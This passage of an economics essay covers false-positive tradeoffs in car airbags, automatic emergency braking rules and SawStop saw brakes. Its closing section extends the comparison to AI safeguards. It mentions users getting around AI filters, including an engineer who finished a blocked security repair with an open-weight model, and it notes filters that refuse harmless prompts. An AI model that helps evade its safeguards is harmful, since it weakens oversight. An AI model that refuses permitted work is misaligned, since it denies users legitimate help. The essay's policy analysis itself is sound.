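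Some Honda side air bags deployed without a side impact. Honda told NHTSA that the control logic left too small a margin around the deployment threshold and could register other signals as a crash. In a 2026 recall, Honda began correcting the threshold directly by having dealers reprogram or replace the control units. If Honda only raised the threshold, the bags might now fail to deploy in some real crashes.

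Under the threshold formula, a carmaker will tolerate too many misses if it pays a larger share of the cost of false positives than of misses. Suppose a needless stop costs $100 on average, mostly because of the small chance of being hit from behind, and a miss costs $20,000. The car should brake when the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.5 percent. If the maker bears 40 percent of the cost of false positives and only 2 percent of the cost of misses, because courts and insurers mostly blame the driver who failed to brake, it will set the car to brake only when the chance exceeds about 9 percent.

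The crash data fit this prediction but can't confirm it. About half of the crashes into the car ahead still happen, which could mean that the brakes are set to trigger too rarely or that the sensors aren't good enough. The newer systems prevent more crashes, so makers have evidently reduced misses, but PARTS did not measure whether needless braking became more or less common.

### A federal test for both errors

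In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule, FMVSS 127, that would bar carmakers from selling new cars whose automatic emergency brakes can't pass a set of track tests. Failing to stop in time could then cost a carmaker a lot of money, even if the car hits only a test dummy.

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out these tests:

| Situation | Test speed of the car | To pass |
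|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car ahead braking | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian crossing, standing or walking ahead | 10 km/h up to 50–65 km/h, depending on the test | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
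| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The last two rows are the false-activation tests. Road crews cover trenches with steel plates, which radar can wrongly register as obstacles. The 0.25 g limit allows a car to lose about 5.5 mph per second, so it can brake noticeably for no reason and still pass.

These two tests cover much less than the tests for misses. They are run at a single speed, in daylight, on a dry road with nothing overhead. A car could pass both and still brake for a bridge or the kind of shadow Tesla's drivers described. A maker that designed its system only to pass all these tests would therefore have more reason to lower its threshold than to raise it. If the threshold had been too high, lowering it could benefit everyone. In the example, raising the maker's share of the cost of a miss from 2 to 40 percent would lower its threshold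 to the joint level of 0.5 percent. Any further increase in that share would make the car brake too readily.

Automotive Fleet reported a claim by the carmakers' trade group that the systems required by the new rule would cause more rear-end collisions. The carmakers have a point about high speeds. A car braking hard needs about 7 meters to stop from 40 km/h but about 28 meters from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, it has to start braking about 1.3 seconds before it would hit a stopped car, when an attentive driver may be about to steer around it. To avoid every collision at high speeds, the system has to act earlier and on weaker evidence.

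The rule would also forbid makers from offering an ordinary off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and for situations such as towing. In most cases the system must return to its normal mode each time the driver starts the car. These limits would protect pedestrians from drivers who would otherwise switch off the brake because it annoys them, but would leave those drivers with any false positives the maker hasn't fixed.

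The government expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Carmakers sued over the rule in January 2025, and the court paused the case while the new administration reviewed it. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explained that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false positives and the risks of unexpected braking.

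*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that calls the delay unnecessary. The delay is easier to defend if carmakers use it to improve their sensors, but they have less reason to pay for that work if they expect another extension.

### A saw brake that destroys itself

SawStop makes table saws that stop the blade when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, which triggers the brake. A block of aluminum springs into the teeth, the blade stops within about five milliseconds, and it drops below the table. The operator usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

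The block sits in a cartridge that works only once, and stopping the blade usually ruins it. A standard cartridge costs about $100, and a decent blade can easily cost another $60. The owner also has to stop work and install the replacements.

SawStop sends a free cartridge to owners who return the used one, if its stored data confirm that the brake stopped for skin. An owner whose brake fired at a wet board normally pays for a new cartridge. One might expect a warranty to do the opposite and cover false triggers rather than correct ones.

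Priest's theory of warranties assigns each loss to whoever can prevent it more cheaply, which fits this policy. Many false positives have causes the owner can avoid, such as very wet wood, foil-backed material or a metal guide touching the blade. An owner who has to cut conductive material can turn the brake off by using a bypass mode. The owner can also make test cuts in this mode and check a light that shows whether the brake would have fired. Once the owner stops the saw, the brake comes back on for the next start.

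The policy also leaves SawStop with less reason to make a false positive cheaper. In 2015, Bosch tried a different design with its Reaxx saw, which used a small gas charge to push the blade below the table without damaging it. SawStop sued over its patents, and a US trade commission barred Bosch from importing the saw. Without that competition, SawStop had little commercial pressure to save its customers' blades.

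### Switching the brake off

Bypassing the brake can make sense for a particular cut. Suppose an injury costs $73,000, the brake would avoid 90 percent of that, and the operator touches the blade once in a million cuts. The brake is worth about 6.6 cents per cut. If a false trigger costs $160, bypassing the brake is cheaper on average when the chance of a false trigger exceeds about 1 in 2,400. The chance may well be that high when cutting a wet board, though it shouldn't be with a dry one.

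People may leave a safety device off after the reason for disabling it has passed. Woodworkers have long removed blade guards, the plastic covers on ordinary saws, because some cuts are impossible with the guard in place. Refitting the guard takes time, so some woodworkers never do it. SawStop avoids this problem by resetting the bypass automatically, so the owner has to choose it each time.

Drivers disabled an earlier safety device on a much larger scale. US rules led carmakers to build most 1974 models so that they wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The sensors could mistake a bag of groceries for a passenger. Partly because of these false positives, many owners disconnected the system, and Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974.

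An owner who works alone with a table saw bears most of the harm from disabling its brake, including the pain and the lost finger, though a health insurer may pay the hospital. When a contractor's employee uses the saw, the contractor pays for the cartridges but the employee risks the injury, so the contractor may bypass the brake too often, even with workers' compensation insurance covering some of the loss.

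### The saw rule that took 22 years to fail

Many more owners avoid the cost of false positives by not buying the brake. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) considered requiring one on every table saw, which would have removed that choice. SawStop's inventor, Stephen Gass, and several associates petitioned for such a rule in 2003. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) revised a proposal the agency first published in 2017.

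The agency estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen more than 49,000 injuries a year, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* gives the National Consumers League's figures of 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a total cost of more than $4 billion. That is about $73,000 per injury, and an economist would count much of it as pain and lost work rather than medical bills.

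Toolmakers replied, in the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, that saws would cost more than twice as much and that some manufacturers might leave the market. Doubling the price of a $400 saw would add $400. If 8 million saws are in use and 49,000 people a year suffer injuries costing $73,000 each, the average saw causes about $450 of harm a year. A brake that prevented half of that harm would repay the extra $400 in less than two years, even if it occasionally ruined a cartridge.

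One reason more people don't buy a saw with a brake is that someone who makes a few shelves a year faces less risk than a cabinetmaker, so the brake is worth less to them than the average suggests. Other buyers probably underestimate their risk. They see the higher price in the shop, and perhaps hear about someone who ruined an expensive blade when a damp board set off the brake, but most have never had a serious injury.

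The toolmakers also argued that voluntary standards, which required better blade guards, were working. But a guard can't help after the owner has removed it, and ENR reported that the agency's analysis found no fall in table-saw injuries from 2010 to 2018.

The rule's effect on competition was a better argument against it. SawStop held many of the relevant patents and would have gained from a rule that made its rivals buy or imitate its technology. In 2024 it offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, but rivals worried about its other patents. When CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the proposal, it criticized rules that impose unnecessary costs and give foreign competitors an unfair advantage (SawStop's parent company is German). CPSC (2025) formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, so buyers still decide whether to pay for a brake.

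### What carries over to language models

Likewise, AI developers adjust their thresholds according to which errors hurt them, and their customers avoid safeguards that cause too much trouble. For example, a deployer may give up Microsoft's copyright indemnity to turn off a strict filter, and the engineer techtipsy used an open-weight model to finish a blocked security repair.

A bypass that resets itself might help with AI safeguards too. A developer could loosen a filter for one verified user and one task, then restore it automatically. The user would have to ask again, but would be less likely to keep access they no longer needed.

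Letting the operator bypass the safety mechanism suits a table saw better than a car or a chatbot, because the person at risk from a saw is usually its operator. If a user loosens a chatbot's filter and it misses something harmful, the victim may be a stranger, just as a driver who switches off automatic emergency braking may hit a pedestrian.

The biggest difference is that attackers try to get past AI safety mechanisms. SawStop can test a few hundred materials, including wet wood, and expect them to behave the same way next year. A carmaker can reasonably set its threshold from last year's false positives, but an AI developer that did so might leave an opening that attackers have since learned to use.

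It is also easier to establish what happened when a brake triggers. Investigators can check whether there was a car ahead, and SawStop can read the data in a cartridge. An AI developer often has no comparable record of what a user intended or did with an answer. A saw company also doesn't have to set its threshold to guard against a disaster that has never happened, as an AI developer may.

Car owners can also complain to NHTSA, which publishes the complaints, requires data from the maker and can order a free repair. This process can be slow, as the Honda cases show. Still, an owner whose Accord brakes for no reason can add to a public case against Honda. No comparable US agency could make Google repair Gemini's filter when it refuses a user's harmless prompt.
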